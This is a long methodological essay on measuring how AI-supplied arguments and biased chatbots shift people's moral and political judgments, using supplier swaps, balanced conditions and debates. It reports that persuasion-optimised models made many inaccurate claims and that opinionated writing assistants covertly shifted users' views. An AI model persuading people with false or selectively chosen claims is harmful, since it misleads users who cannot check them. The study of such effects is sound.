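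The footbridge experiment gives better evidence of a null effect than the laptop study does. The same kind of rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 90% interval of −14 to +1 points for how much arguments changed the gap between opposite recommendations. For that dilemma and those arguments, the reasons are quite unlikely to have added much. However, participants in this experiment could also supply the obvious reasons themselves.

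Costello and colleagues assessed their null results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference. For the features that seemed not to matter in the first experiment, the data favoured no difference by factors of about 4 to 9. But the researchers note that each comparison could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half of the full effect. The experiment could easily have missed a feature that contributed 3 points.

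### Persuasive reasons can be false

When reasons move ratings, that part of the shift is not necessarily reflective improvement. Raters who respond to reasons are not simply copying a verdict, but the reasons may be false, or true but selectively chosen, and raters often have no way to check.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this risk in three experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or concentrating on facts and evidence. They used a model to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the conversations, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

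The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. The share of its claims that the researchers rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

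The false claims look like a by-product of producing so many claims, and they don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told a version of the Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but the model did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

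This weakens the case for treating the effect of reasons as a sign of good judgment. If participants had been good at telling true claims from false ones, a less accurate model should have persuaded them less. Instead, the number of claims predicted persuasion. In another comparison, the researchers trained models on highly persuasive conversations, and the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points without a clear gain in persuasion.

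These experiments measured political opinions, and each model was trying to persuade. A chatbot that simply informs people may be much more accurate. Still, the experiments show that removing the factual claims from a message can weaken it even when many of those claims are wrong. Adding messages with true but irrelevant facts would be useful because it could show whether a large number of claims is persuasive by itself or only when the claims bear on the issue.

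### Splitting the fifteen points

In the hospital example, a new group of raters gets a message of the same length as model A's. It recommends the hospital's decision and then retells the case. Their mean rises from 40 to 50. The group with no information had reached 42, and the group that talked to model A had reached 55. The 15 points therefore divide as follows:

(42 − 40) + (50 − 42) + (55 − 50) = 2 + 8 + 5.

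Asking again accounts for 2 points, the recommendation for 8 and the reasons for 5. Deference could plausibly explain at most those 8 points at this stage, and some of them may come from reasons the raters thought of themselves.

The 5 points are what the reasons add for people who already have the recommendation, and the reasons might do more without it. Suppose another group gets only the reasons and ends at 52. Compared with no information, the reasons alone then move the rating by 10 points and the recommendation alone by 8, but together they move it by only 13. The effects overlap, perhaps because raters who hear good reasons can guess the recommendation. The effect attributed to the reasons is 10 points if the researcher adds them first and 5 if last, so a study should report all four group means rather than a single split.

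If individual changes vary as much as in the calculations above, a study would also need about 300 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of reasons. With 100 per group, it would miss that effect more often than not, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that any message would have moved the ratings as much.

Even a well-measured 5 points could come from a one-sided choice of facts, such as giving the survival figures without their uncertainty.

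## Does the rating follow the bias of whoever supplies the information?

Model A's bias towards saving the most lives may have affected which facts it supplied. Researchers can test how much this mattered with a supplier swap, in which another group of raters discusses the same case with model B, which is biased towards first come, first served.

### How to run the swap

A basic version has six steps:

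1. Choose the cases, and write down which way each supplier should push the rating on each one.
2. Build two suppliers with opposite leanings, and check those leanings before any rater meets them.
3. Assign raters at random to supplier A, supplier B or no information.
4. Keep the format the same for A and B, including the wording of the case, the time allowed and the name shown for the supplier.
5. Have all three groups rate the cases, and keep everyone in the analysis, even raters who ignored their supplier.
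6. Compare the group means for each case as well as overall, since two suppliers may disagree about one case and agree about another.

Naming a supplier matters because raters react to what they believe about its leaning. In an experiment with 2,144 people reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot was less able to correct misconceptions when participants had read that it was biased against their party. If raters knew the leaning of only one of the two suppliers, researchers could not separate the effect of knowing the leaning from the effect of the leaning itself.

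Researchers also need to record which way each rater moved. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or stayed balanced. Of those who talked with the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those who talked with the reinforcing one, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages do not show whether supporters and opponents of a policy moved toward the position their chatbot favoured.

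### Building suppliers with known leanings

The cleanest method is to give one model two opposed sets of instructions, so that both versions have the same knowledge, speed and general style. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to suggest text to people writing about whether social media is good for society, with one version arguing that it is and the other that it isn't. At first, the model tended to abandon its assigned side when a writer argued strongly against it. The researchers fixed this by inserting a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence. Without such a check, a supplier may show the least bias to the raters who disagree with it most.

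Strong instructions show what a biased model can do, but most chatbots have less obvious leanings. A more realistic test uses different models with their usual leanings, though these models may also differ in accuracy, length and charm. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the leanings of 43 models by having them answer survey questions and vote on bills and court cases. Leanings varied by topic; Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on immigration and conservative ones on policing. The researchers therefore chose their suppliers separately for each topic. This matters just as much for moral cases, because a model that favours saving the most lives in a hospital may not favour it in a war.

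People can also supply the information, but it is hard to give them the same format as a chatbot. In the immigration part of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), human advocates spoke in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while chatbots had up to 500 seconds of conversation. All of them argued for immigration, so the study compared kinds of persuader, not leanings. Testing whether ratings follow the supplier's leaning would need human advocates on both sides, preferably with the same time and medium as the chatbots.

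Researchers can also keep the facts the same and change only how the supplier presents them. The chatbots in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave consistent facts about public spending but framed them in pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. Alternatively, researchers can keep the tone the same and change which facts the supplier gives. For the hospital case, they could draw up one list of verified facts, then give model A the facts that support the decision and model B the facts that count against it. Any difference between the groups would then come from the selection, since both models would have supplied only true facts.

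It is hard for raters to notice that a supplier has selected the information they see. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an opinionated assistant and accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could consider only the ideas the assistant offered, so judging each suggestion carefully did not protect them from a one-sided set.

Researchers should check the suppliers' leanings in the kind of conversation that raters will have, however the suppliers were built. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people to label a sample of the assistant's suggestions, 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun. Answers to a questionnaire are a less reliable guide. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most of 43 models gave strongly liberal answers to survey questions. But when they put real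 users' political questions to several models, a panel of three other models classified between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral.

### From three means to two numbers

In the hospital example, raters who talk to model A end at 55, those who talk to model B end at 37 and those who get no information end at 42. The two suppliers' groups are 18 points apart, and half of that gap is the supplier effect in each direction:

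supplier effect = (YA − YB) / 2 = (55 − 37) / 2 = 9.

The midpoint between the two groups is 46, and its distance from the no-information group is the common shift:

common shift = (YA + YB) / 2 − Y0 = 46 − 42 = 4.

On this account, discussing the case raises the rating by 4 points with either model. A's leaning adds another 9 points, and B's leaning subtracts 9.

The formula gives a common upward shift even though B's raters ended below the no-information group and the two groups did not visibly move in the same direction. It assumes that both conversations contained something that pushed the rating up, perhaps a closer look at the patients' chances, and that B's leaning outweighed it.

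This calculation assumes that the two suppliers pull equally hard. Let c be the common shift, a the pull of model A and b the pull of model B. Then

YA = Y0 + c + a,

YB = Y0 + c − b.

These two equations have three unknowns, so the data show that a and b add up to 18 points, but not how large each one is.

| Assumption | A's pull | B's pull | Common shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B pulls twice as hard | 6 | 12 | 7 |
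| Both pull equally | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| A pulls twice as hard | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| A pulls three times as hard | 13.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

All four rows fit the same three group means, so the swap gives good evidence that the supplier mattered but much weaker evidence about what the suppliers had in common. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 300 raters per group and a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error is about 0.9 points for the supplier effect and 1.6 for the common shift. Even if both models pulled the ratings equally strongly, the common shift could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points.

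Having raters talk to a chatbot designed to be neutral would help test the assumption that models A and B shifted ratings by equal amounts. If these raters ended at 46, the assumption would look reasonable. If they ended at 43, model A probably shifted ratings about twice as far as B did. Even a slight bias in the chatbot would distort this estimate, though.

### A rule-minded model and an outcome-minded one

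Lyu and colleagues ran a supplier swap on moral judgments. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and another to reason from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences. A validation study confirmed that each version's answers matched its principles.

In Study 1, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, in two or three exchanges on average, and judged it again. The researchers scored the judgments by process dissociation, which estimates a person's concern for rules against harm separately from their concern for outcomes.

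The method uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten incongruent dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, such as killing one person to save a village, so the two principles conflict. In ten congruent dilemmas, a similar act achieves much less, such as killing one person to spare a village some inconvenience, so both principles reject it. Let U be the probability that a person decides by outcomes, and D the probability that they reject the harm on principle when outcomes do not decide. Then

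share rejected, congruent = U + (1 − U) × D,

share rejected, incongruent = (1 − U) × D.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. Dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose a rater rejects the harm in 8 of the 10 congruent dilemmas and 4 of the 10 incongruent ones. Then U is 0.4 and D is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. After a conversation, the rater rejects the harm in 2 of the incongruent dilemmas. If they now reject it in 9 of the congruent ones, U has risen to 0.7 while D is still 0.67, so they have become more concerned with outcomes. If they reject it in 6 of the congruent ones, U is still 0.4 but D has halved to 0.33, so they have become less troubled by harm. The number of approvals on the incongruent dilemmas is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish these two changes.

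After the conversations in Study 1, the deontological model's group scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on concern for rules, and the utilitarian model's group scored 0.98 higher on concern for outcomes. These differences were large, and smaller ones remained two weeks later. The analysis left out 34 people who did not complete all three sessions, but dropouts are unlikely to explain the result because the groups had almost identical scores before the conversations.

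Study 1 had no group without a model, so the cause of the shift common to both groups is unknown. Averaged over the two groups, concern for rules rose by 0.39 and concern for outcomes by 0.34, in standardised units. People may answer differently the second time, and the two models may also have shifted answers in the same direction on the congruent dilemmas, where their principles agree. The missing group does not undermine the gap between the two groups, because judging the dilemmas a second time should have affected both equally.

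Study 2 included the missing group, people who judged the dilemmas alone. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to do this or to discuss the dilemmas with one of the two models. The first three columns of numbers are the group means. The last two are calculated with the formulas above, assuming equal pulls.

| Concern for | Deontological model | Utilitarian model | No model | Supplier effect | Common shift |
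| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 0.45 | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Outcomes | −0.59 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.61 | about 0 |

On concern for outcomes, the models moved people by almost exactly the same amount in opposite directions, so there is no sign of a common shift. On concern for rules, the deontological model raised the score by 0.63, while the utilitarian model lowered it by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The formula gives a common shift of 0.27. But a model that argues from consequences may have little effect on how much people care about rules. If its arguments had no effect, the whole change of −0.10 would be the common shift. This second reading is at least as plausible as the first, and the three means cannot show which is correct.

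After the dilemmas, everyone in Study 2 rated 11 proposed policies that neither model had discussed. People who had talked to the deontological model cared more about rules, and people who cared more about rules tended to oppose the policies. The indirect effect, calculated by multiplying these two links, was negative for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for willingness to vote for each of the 11. On seven-point scales, agreement fell by an estimated 0.52 points for abortion freedom, 0.44 for mandatory vaccinations and 0.31 for permitting torture of terrorists. The utilitarian model's effect on concern for outcomes had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

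Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with strong moral rules prefer to leave policies as they are, because supporting a change makes them feel responsible for any wrong that follows. This would explain why opposition extended to policies favoured by the left and those favoured by the right. But all 11 proposals were changes, so a better test would include some that kept an existing policy. The indirect effects are also weaker evidence than the gap in moral scores, because the researchers randomly assigned the models but not people's concern for rules, and something else may explain the link between that concern and policy views. The deontological model also made people less concerned with outcomes, which could itself have affected their policy views.

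### Raters who thought they would have judged the same anyway

An earlier experiment got opposing advice from one chatbot without telling it to take sides. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Each participant then read one of six such answers before judging either the footbridge dilemma or a version in which someone could switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. Participants' judgments followed the advice in both versions, and in the footbridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority view.

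When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without advice, 80% said yes. The swap provides a check on this claim. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so if people could tell what they would have thought without advice, the unaided judgments they reported should have been about the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, these judgments still followed the advice. Participants tended to think that other people were easier to influence, with only 67% saying that the others would have made the same judgment without advice.

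Like the team's other footbridge experiment, this one had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far either kind of advice moved people. The size of the difference between their effects is also uncertain, because the analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Participants who barely read the advice were probably less likely to follow it and to remember it, so excluding them would make the advice look more influential than it was across the whole sample. In their study of political chatbots, Aldahoul and colleagues took the safer course of keeping 391 cases in which a participant let the timer run out without writing anything, then confirmed that dropping them changed the results little.

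### Biased assistants and political chatbots

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues is a nearly symmetrical swap. Its 1,506 participants wrote about social media with the favourable assistant, with the critical one or alone. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations in one direction, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other. If the two assistants pulled equally hard, the supplier effect is about 0.2 standard deviations each way and the common shift is close to zero. Few participants noticed the leaning. Only 10% of those whose own view matched it thought the suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those whose view did not.

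Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, ran two further experiments with 2,582 participants in all for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the assistant in the first experiment always favoured standardised testing. It moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing without it, and had more effect than a list of the same arguments.

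This was only half of a swap, because no group had an assistant that opposed testing. Some of the shift might have occurred with any assistant that got people to think about schools. In the second experiment, the assistant leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others, and opinions moved toward its positions, so a general drift toward one political side cannot explain the results. But it still leaned only one way on each topic. Warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect, unlike the messages about bias against a participant's own party, which may have worked better because they gave people a personal reason to resist.

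Of these political experiments, the one by Aldahoul and colleagues swapped the supplier's bias most fully. In it, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a participant talked for three minutes to a conservative, liberal or neutral model, or had no conversation. Some of the conservative and liberal models had instructions to argue their side, while others had instructions only to stay on the topic. Participants did not state their position to the model beforehand, so it could not begin by agreeing with them.

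Instructed models persuaded people in both directions, though not equally. Suppose someone would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either side. The published odds ratios imply that this person would have a 68% chance of choosing the conservative side after talking to a conservative model and a 39% chance after talking to a liberal one. The formulas give a supplier effect of about 14 points each way and a common shift of about 4 points toward the conservative side.

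The neutral conversation, which provides a check on that common shift, left the chance at about 51%. This suggests that the conservative models had a stronger effect, and that talking about politics did not by itself make people more conservative. But the 90% interval, 46% to 56%, is wide enough to include a true common shift of 4 points. Ruling that out would have required many more participants in the neutral group.

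Models without instructions had no detectable effect, and the results rule out an effect as large as the smallest one the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful. This is reassuring about brief chats with ordinary models, but it does not show that people resist mild bias. Only half of the uninstructed conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the earlier tests, compared with 60% of the instructed ones. The uninstructed models may have shown little of their earlier leaning in conversation, in which case the swap gave raters two similar suppliers.

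### Better arguments or a better advocate?

With one advocate on each side, researchers cannot tell from the three group means whether a model moved the ratings more because its side had stronger arguments or because it argued more skilfully. Suppose model A pulls the hospital ratings by 12 points and model B by only 6. The arguments for saving the most lives may be better, or A may simply write more clearly or choose more vivid examples.

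Researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the side it argues by having each model argue both sides. If model A moves ratings by 12 points whichever side it takes and model B moves them by 6, the difference comes from the models. If both models move ratings by 12 points when defending the hospital and by 6 when criticising it, the difference comes from the side. Using one model for both sides, as Jakesch and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues did, removes some of the difference in skill but not all of it, because a model may have learned to make one kind of argument better than another.

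Even if one side persuades raters more whoever argues for it, that side may not have better reasons. Raters may already have considered the case for first come, first served, but not have seen the survival figures. They may also have already been sympathetic to saving the most lives, and any competent advocate could have drawn that sympathy out. The political experiments are similarly ambiguous, since conservative models may have shifted participants more because their arguments were better, because they argued more skilfully, or because participants had heard the liberal arguments more often.

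Asking independent readers to grade the arguments would help only if they could judge moral reasons better than the raters can. Each rater in a swap is also poorly placed to judge, because they have heard only one advocate and none of the replies.

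## What changes when raters hear the best case on each side?

In a balanced condition, every rater hears the case for each side. In the hospital example, a new group would hear model A's argument for the patient most likely to survive and model B's argument for the patient who arrived first. If model A's effect depended on omitting the reasons to favor the other patient, much of that effect should disappear once model B's argument supplies them.

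### Four ways to present both sides

In the simplest version, the researcher puts both cases in one text and compares its readers with people who read only one case. This comparison is confounded by length. If each case takes 200 words, the balanced group reads 400 words and the one-sided groups read 200. Giving every group the same number of words removes this difference, but then the balanced group sees only half of each side's case.

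Raters can also hear the two cases one after the other, in random order, which lets the researcher collect a rating after each. Suppose final ratings average 49 when A comes last and 43 when B does. Coming last then moves the rating 3 points in a case's favor, and the midpoint of 46 is a better estimate of the rating after both cases than the 49 a researcher would get by always putting A last.

In a debate, two models argue in front of the rater and answer each other. Raters learn which claims withstand a reply, which they cannot learn from two separate statements. To measure the effect of the exchange, the researcher needs another group that reads only the two opening statements.

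In a rebuttal design, the supplier argues against whatever the rater said first. Someone who approved of the hospital's decision, for example, hears the argument against it. Raters are supposed to know the argument for their own view already, though many will never have worked one out. Useful comparison groups are people who hear an argument for their first answer and people who rate the case twice without hearing any argument.

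### What the ratings could look like

The hospital raters ended at 42 without information, 55 after hearing only A and 37 after hearing only B. If each case moves people as far as it did on its own, the balanced group should end at 42 + 13 − 5 = 50. If people settle halfway between the two cases, it should end at 46. Telling these predictions apart would take about 950 raters per group, given the spread of ratings assumed earlier, because the first combines three uncertain means.

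If the balanced group returns to 42, the two cases have cancelled each other out, and the shift in the one-sided groups probably depended heavily on what each advocate omitted. If it ends near 55, A's case outweighed B's, which had little effect on raters who had also heard A's.

A mean of 46 can also hide polarisation. Half of the raters might end at 66 and the other half at 26, because each rater accepted the arguments for the side they already favoured and dismissed the rest. The study should therefore report the spread of the ratings, and whether raters who started high went up while those who started low went down.

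Raters may also keep their scores but become less sure of them, which the researcher will miss without a separate question about confidence. Lower confidence would be reasonable in a close case, but in an easy case it might mean that a skilled advocate had confused people.

### When balanced arguments do not cancel out

Political scientists met this problem in research on framing, which means influencing opinion by stressing one aspect of an issue. For example, a limit on urban growth can be presented as a matter of protecting green space or as a matter of money. Most earlier experiments compared people who saw one frame with people who saw none, and found strong effects. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, argued that this exaggerated how much framing matters in real politics, where both sides usually get to speak. They wrote a strong and a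 weak frame for each side of an issue and randomly assigned people to see different ones. Competition between frames changed their effects but did not remove them, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it.

Having a strong and a weak case for each side is useful because a balanced condition can be subtly unfair. If the hospital study paired a strong case for survival chances with a weak one for the queue, raters would hear both sides, but the result would still favour the hospital.

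Corral and Rutchick (2023) tested how balanced arguments affect moral judgments. In their first two experiments, 1,605 people read either the footbridge dilemma or the switch dilemma. Most people disapprove of pushing someone off the footbridge but approve of switching the trolley to a second track. Some participants rated the act straight away. Others first read eight arguments and ticked the ones they were considering. The eight arguments all supported the usual judgment, all opposed it, or were split four and four.

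In the switch dilemma, the arguments for the usual judgment had no detectable effect, while both the arguments against it and the balanced set made people less approving. In both experiments, Corral and Rutchick found no significant difference between people who read four arguments on each side and people who read eight against. They suggest that people already look for reasons to support their first intuition, so a list of such reasons adds little. If that is right, a balanced text is not neutral in its effects, because it mostly adds considerations the reader had overlooked.

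In the footbridge dilemma, by contrast, the balanced set had no detectable effect in either experiment, and the eight opposing arguments had one only in the second. Intuitions about pushing someone to his death may be harder to change with arguments. People who read both sides were more confident than everyone else in the first experiment but not in the second, and neither experiment showed that reading both sides made people less confident.

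Corral and Rutchick did not ask participants for a rating before they read the arguments, and they defined the usual judgment as the one most people make. As a result, some participants who read "opposing" arguments already agreed with them. The averages are informative, but they cannot show whether individuals polarised.

### Does time to think help good arguments win?

A balanced condition would be more valuable if raters gave better arguments more weight. An experiment in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) bears on this. Participants read a scenario about incest between consenting adult siblings, which people tend to condemn however well someone argues for it. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings' behaviour was acceptable, and rated the behaviour either immediately or after two minutes to reflect.

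The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only when they had time to reflect. This looks like the effect of reasoning. If people had simply deferred to whatever argument they were given, its strength should not have mattered, and extra time should not have made it matter more.

But the experiment was small. Sykora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, put the sample at 142, or about 35 people in each of the four groups. The claim is about a difference between two differences, namely how much more the strong argument achieved with time than without it. With groups of 35, the standard error of that estimate is about a third of a standard deviation, so the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of nearly a full standard deviation.

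*Two Preregistered Replications of Paxton, Ungar, and Greene* (2022) used the same scenario in two experiments, with 347 and 717 Czech students. By the same calculation, they could detect effects of about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations, respectively. In the smaller experiment, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. In the larger one, the strong argument did slightly better, by about the same amount with and without the two minutes to think. The original effect may still exist in some other setting or population, but the replications are much stronger evidence than the original experiment.

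A third experiment by Corral and Rutchick, with 1,001 people, offers a little support for the value of time. In the switch dilemma, waiting two minutes without any arguments changed nothing. People who read opposing arguments and then waited gave a mean approval of 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for those who answered right after reading. The difference was barely significant. Even if the difference is real, it shows that arguments can have more effect when people have time to absorb them, which would help bad arguments as well as good ones.

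### Arguing against the first answer

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, which lacks a human comparison, uses the rebuttal design. Fifty-six adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 rated the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The experimenter reminded each person of their first answer and then played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it from five perspectives. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the dilemma again.

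In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants changed their judgment from "appropriate" to "inappropriate" or the reverse, as did 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Older adults reversed more often than younger ones (39% versus 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% versus 32% in the footbridge dilemma), although the overall age difference was not statistically significant. The difference may not be due to age, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse. Trust in AI made no clear difference, as in the experiments by Landes and colleagues.

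Some of these people would have changed their answer anyway. In the week-long retest by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 10% crossed the midpoint on the footbridge dilemma without hearing any argument. The comparison is rough because their scale had a neutral option and they left more time between ratings, but instability probably explains only a minority of the reversals. Participants may also have taken the counterargument as a sign that they had got something wrong. The researchers didn't explain until after the last rating that the AI would have argued against either answer.

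A further problem is that a rebuttal design pushes any group toward an even split, whatever the merits of the arguments. Let s be the share of people who approve at first, and p the chance that a person reverses after hearing the opposing case. If p is the same on both sides, then

share approving afterwards = s × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p.

In the switch dilemma, 65% of raters at first approved of sacrificing one person. If 32% of raters on each side reversed their judgment, approval would fall to 55%. In the footbridge dilemma, 27% approved at first, and if 37% on each side reversed, approval would rise to 44%. Approval would move in opposite directions only because the majorities started on different sides. The reversal rate for each starting position is therefore more useful than the change in overall approval. If 45% of approvers reversed and only 15% of disapprovers did, the case against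 sacrifice would have been more persuasive.

In an older study with a human challenger, the effect was smaller. Stanley and colleagues (2019) describe how an experimenter countered people's reasons for condemning Julie and Mark, a couple in a standard scenario for studying taboo violations. The share of people who said that what the couple did was OK rose from 20% before the exchange to 32% afterwards. Most people held to their judgment even though they had failed to defend it. The two studies differ in the cases, the format and the decade, so we can learn little from them about whether ChatGPT argues better than a person. Testing that would require a human-written counterargument to the same dilemma, shown in the same way.

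### Two models in front of a human judge

In a debate, the rater hears the opposing case instead of having to come up with it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used this design for factual claims. A judge first decided whether a claim was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One copy of GPT-4o then argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, both citing sources the researchers provided. In each of three rounds, both debaters spoke, and then the judge could question either one. After the debate, the judge gave a new verdict and confidence score, with a written justification.

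Other judges spent three rounds with a single GPT-4o consultant, who argued for one side and answered their questions. The consultant also had access to sources, so the main difference from debate was the lack of an opponent. Judges who saw a debate assessed the claims better than those who had a consultant.

The advantage of debate over a lone consultant may come more from guaranteeing that the right answer has an advocate than from the exchange between the debaters. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer can badly mislead raters when no one defends the right one. Adding a group that reads both opening statements but no replies would help to separate the two explanations.

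Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also report that debate helps people but not weaker AI models. This is a reason for caution about testing a debate format on simulated raters to save money, since they may not respond as people would.

A debate about the hospital bed could improve the factual part of raters' judgments. If model A gives the survival figures without their uncertainty, pointing this out would help model B's case, and A can answer with how often such estimates turn out wrong. A short quiz afterwards would show whether raters in the debate group understood the patients' chances better than those in the one-sided groups. The debate can also show how much raters end up thinking survival should count against waiting one's turn, but without an answer key, researchers cannot say whether the raters are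 right or have corrected themselves.

Debates are also harder to standardise than texts. A rater who asks good questions gets a better debate than one who asks none, so two raters in the same condition may receive quite different information.

### What does "balanced" mean?

To present the best case on each side, a researcher has to decide whether the two cases are balanced. There are at least three ways to decide this, and each involves a judgment.

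| Meaning of balance | In the hospital study | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal length | 200 words for each patient's claim | Both claims deserve the same space |
| Equal persuasive force | Edit the texts until each moves a test group equally far | Neither claim should win with this audience |
| Proportion to the merits | More space for the better-supported claim | Somebody already knows which claim that is |

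Equal length is the easiest kind of balance to check and depends least on the researcher's opinion. But some reasons take longer to explain. "She was here first" needs four words, while a fair account of survival estimates may need a hundred. Equal amounts of argument can also have very unequal effects. In the switch dilemma, four arguments on each side moved people in only one direction.

To match persuasive force, researchers would first test each text on its own. Suppose the case for survival moves a test group by 12 points and the case for the queue moves it by 6. They could then shorten the first text or strengthen the second until both move people by 8. The balanced group will then tend to end where it began because the texts were matched to produce that result. If the case for survival was more persuasive because it was better, matching has removed the difference the study was meant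 to detect. The match also holds only for similar audiences, so two texts that are equally persuasive to students may not be equally persuasive to nurses. Matching is still useful for other questions, such as whether hearing both sides polarises people or lowers their confidence.

Giving arguments space according to their merit avoids giving a poor argument more attention than it deserves, but it requires known correct answers, which moral questions lack. Researchers can let a panel of experts decide, much as deliberative polls rely on experts for their briefing materials, but this leaves the judgment to whoever chose the panel.

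Critics call equal treatment false balance because giving a weak position as much room as a strong one may lead people to think a settled question is open. They are right about factual matters. Suppose one text presents survival rates from thousands of patients, and another, equally long, presents a rumour that doctors invent such figures. Raters who read both would be worse informed than raters who read only the first.

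Defenders of equal space can reply that nobody has shown which position is weaker in a disputed moral case, so giving one side less space would assume the conclusion. Equal space also does not force raters to give both sides equal weight. They can read 200 words for each patient and still find one claim much stronger, and the study tests whether they do.

This reply works for values but not for facts, which suggests treating the two separately. Researchers can agree on a list of verified facts, give the full list to both advocates and every rater, and balance only the arguments about what the hospital should do given those facts. That removes the worst cases of false balance, but researchers still have to choose which positions get an advocate. No one would commission 200 words in favour of giving the bed to the patient who shares the doctor's religion, and leaving that view out is a moral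 judgment, though an easy one. For harder choices, researchers could run two versions of the balanced condition, one that gives each side equal length and one in which a panel divides the space. If the two groups end at about the same rating, the definition of balance did not matter much for that case.

### When no rival can match one advocate

These definitions all concern the texts or the time each side gets, but a debate can also be lopsided because one advocate is much more skilled. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how large that imbalance can be. In four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

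Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online recruits by 4.7. A group of 56 competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

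The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their messages became longer and contained more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. As in the team's earlier work, the number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Whether participants thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

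Each person in these conversations heard only one persuader, and the topics were policies instead of moral cases. Most of the AI's lead also faded, falling to 1.5 points among people who answered again five to ten months later. Still, the results suggest that if a model argued one side of the hospital case and an expert human argued the other, the model's side would gain about 4 points whichever side it was on, assuming their effects simply added up.

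Having the two advocates switch sides for half of the raters corrects only the average across the study, because each rater still hears one case argued better than the other. Limiting the length and speed of messages makes the contest more even for each rater, and these experiments suggest it can work well. However, people who ask a chatbot for moral advice at home get its answers without those limits.

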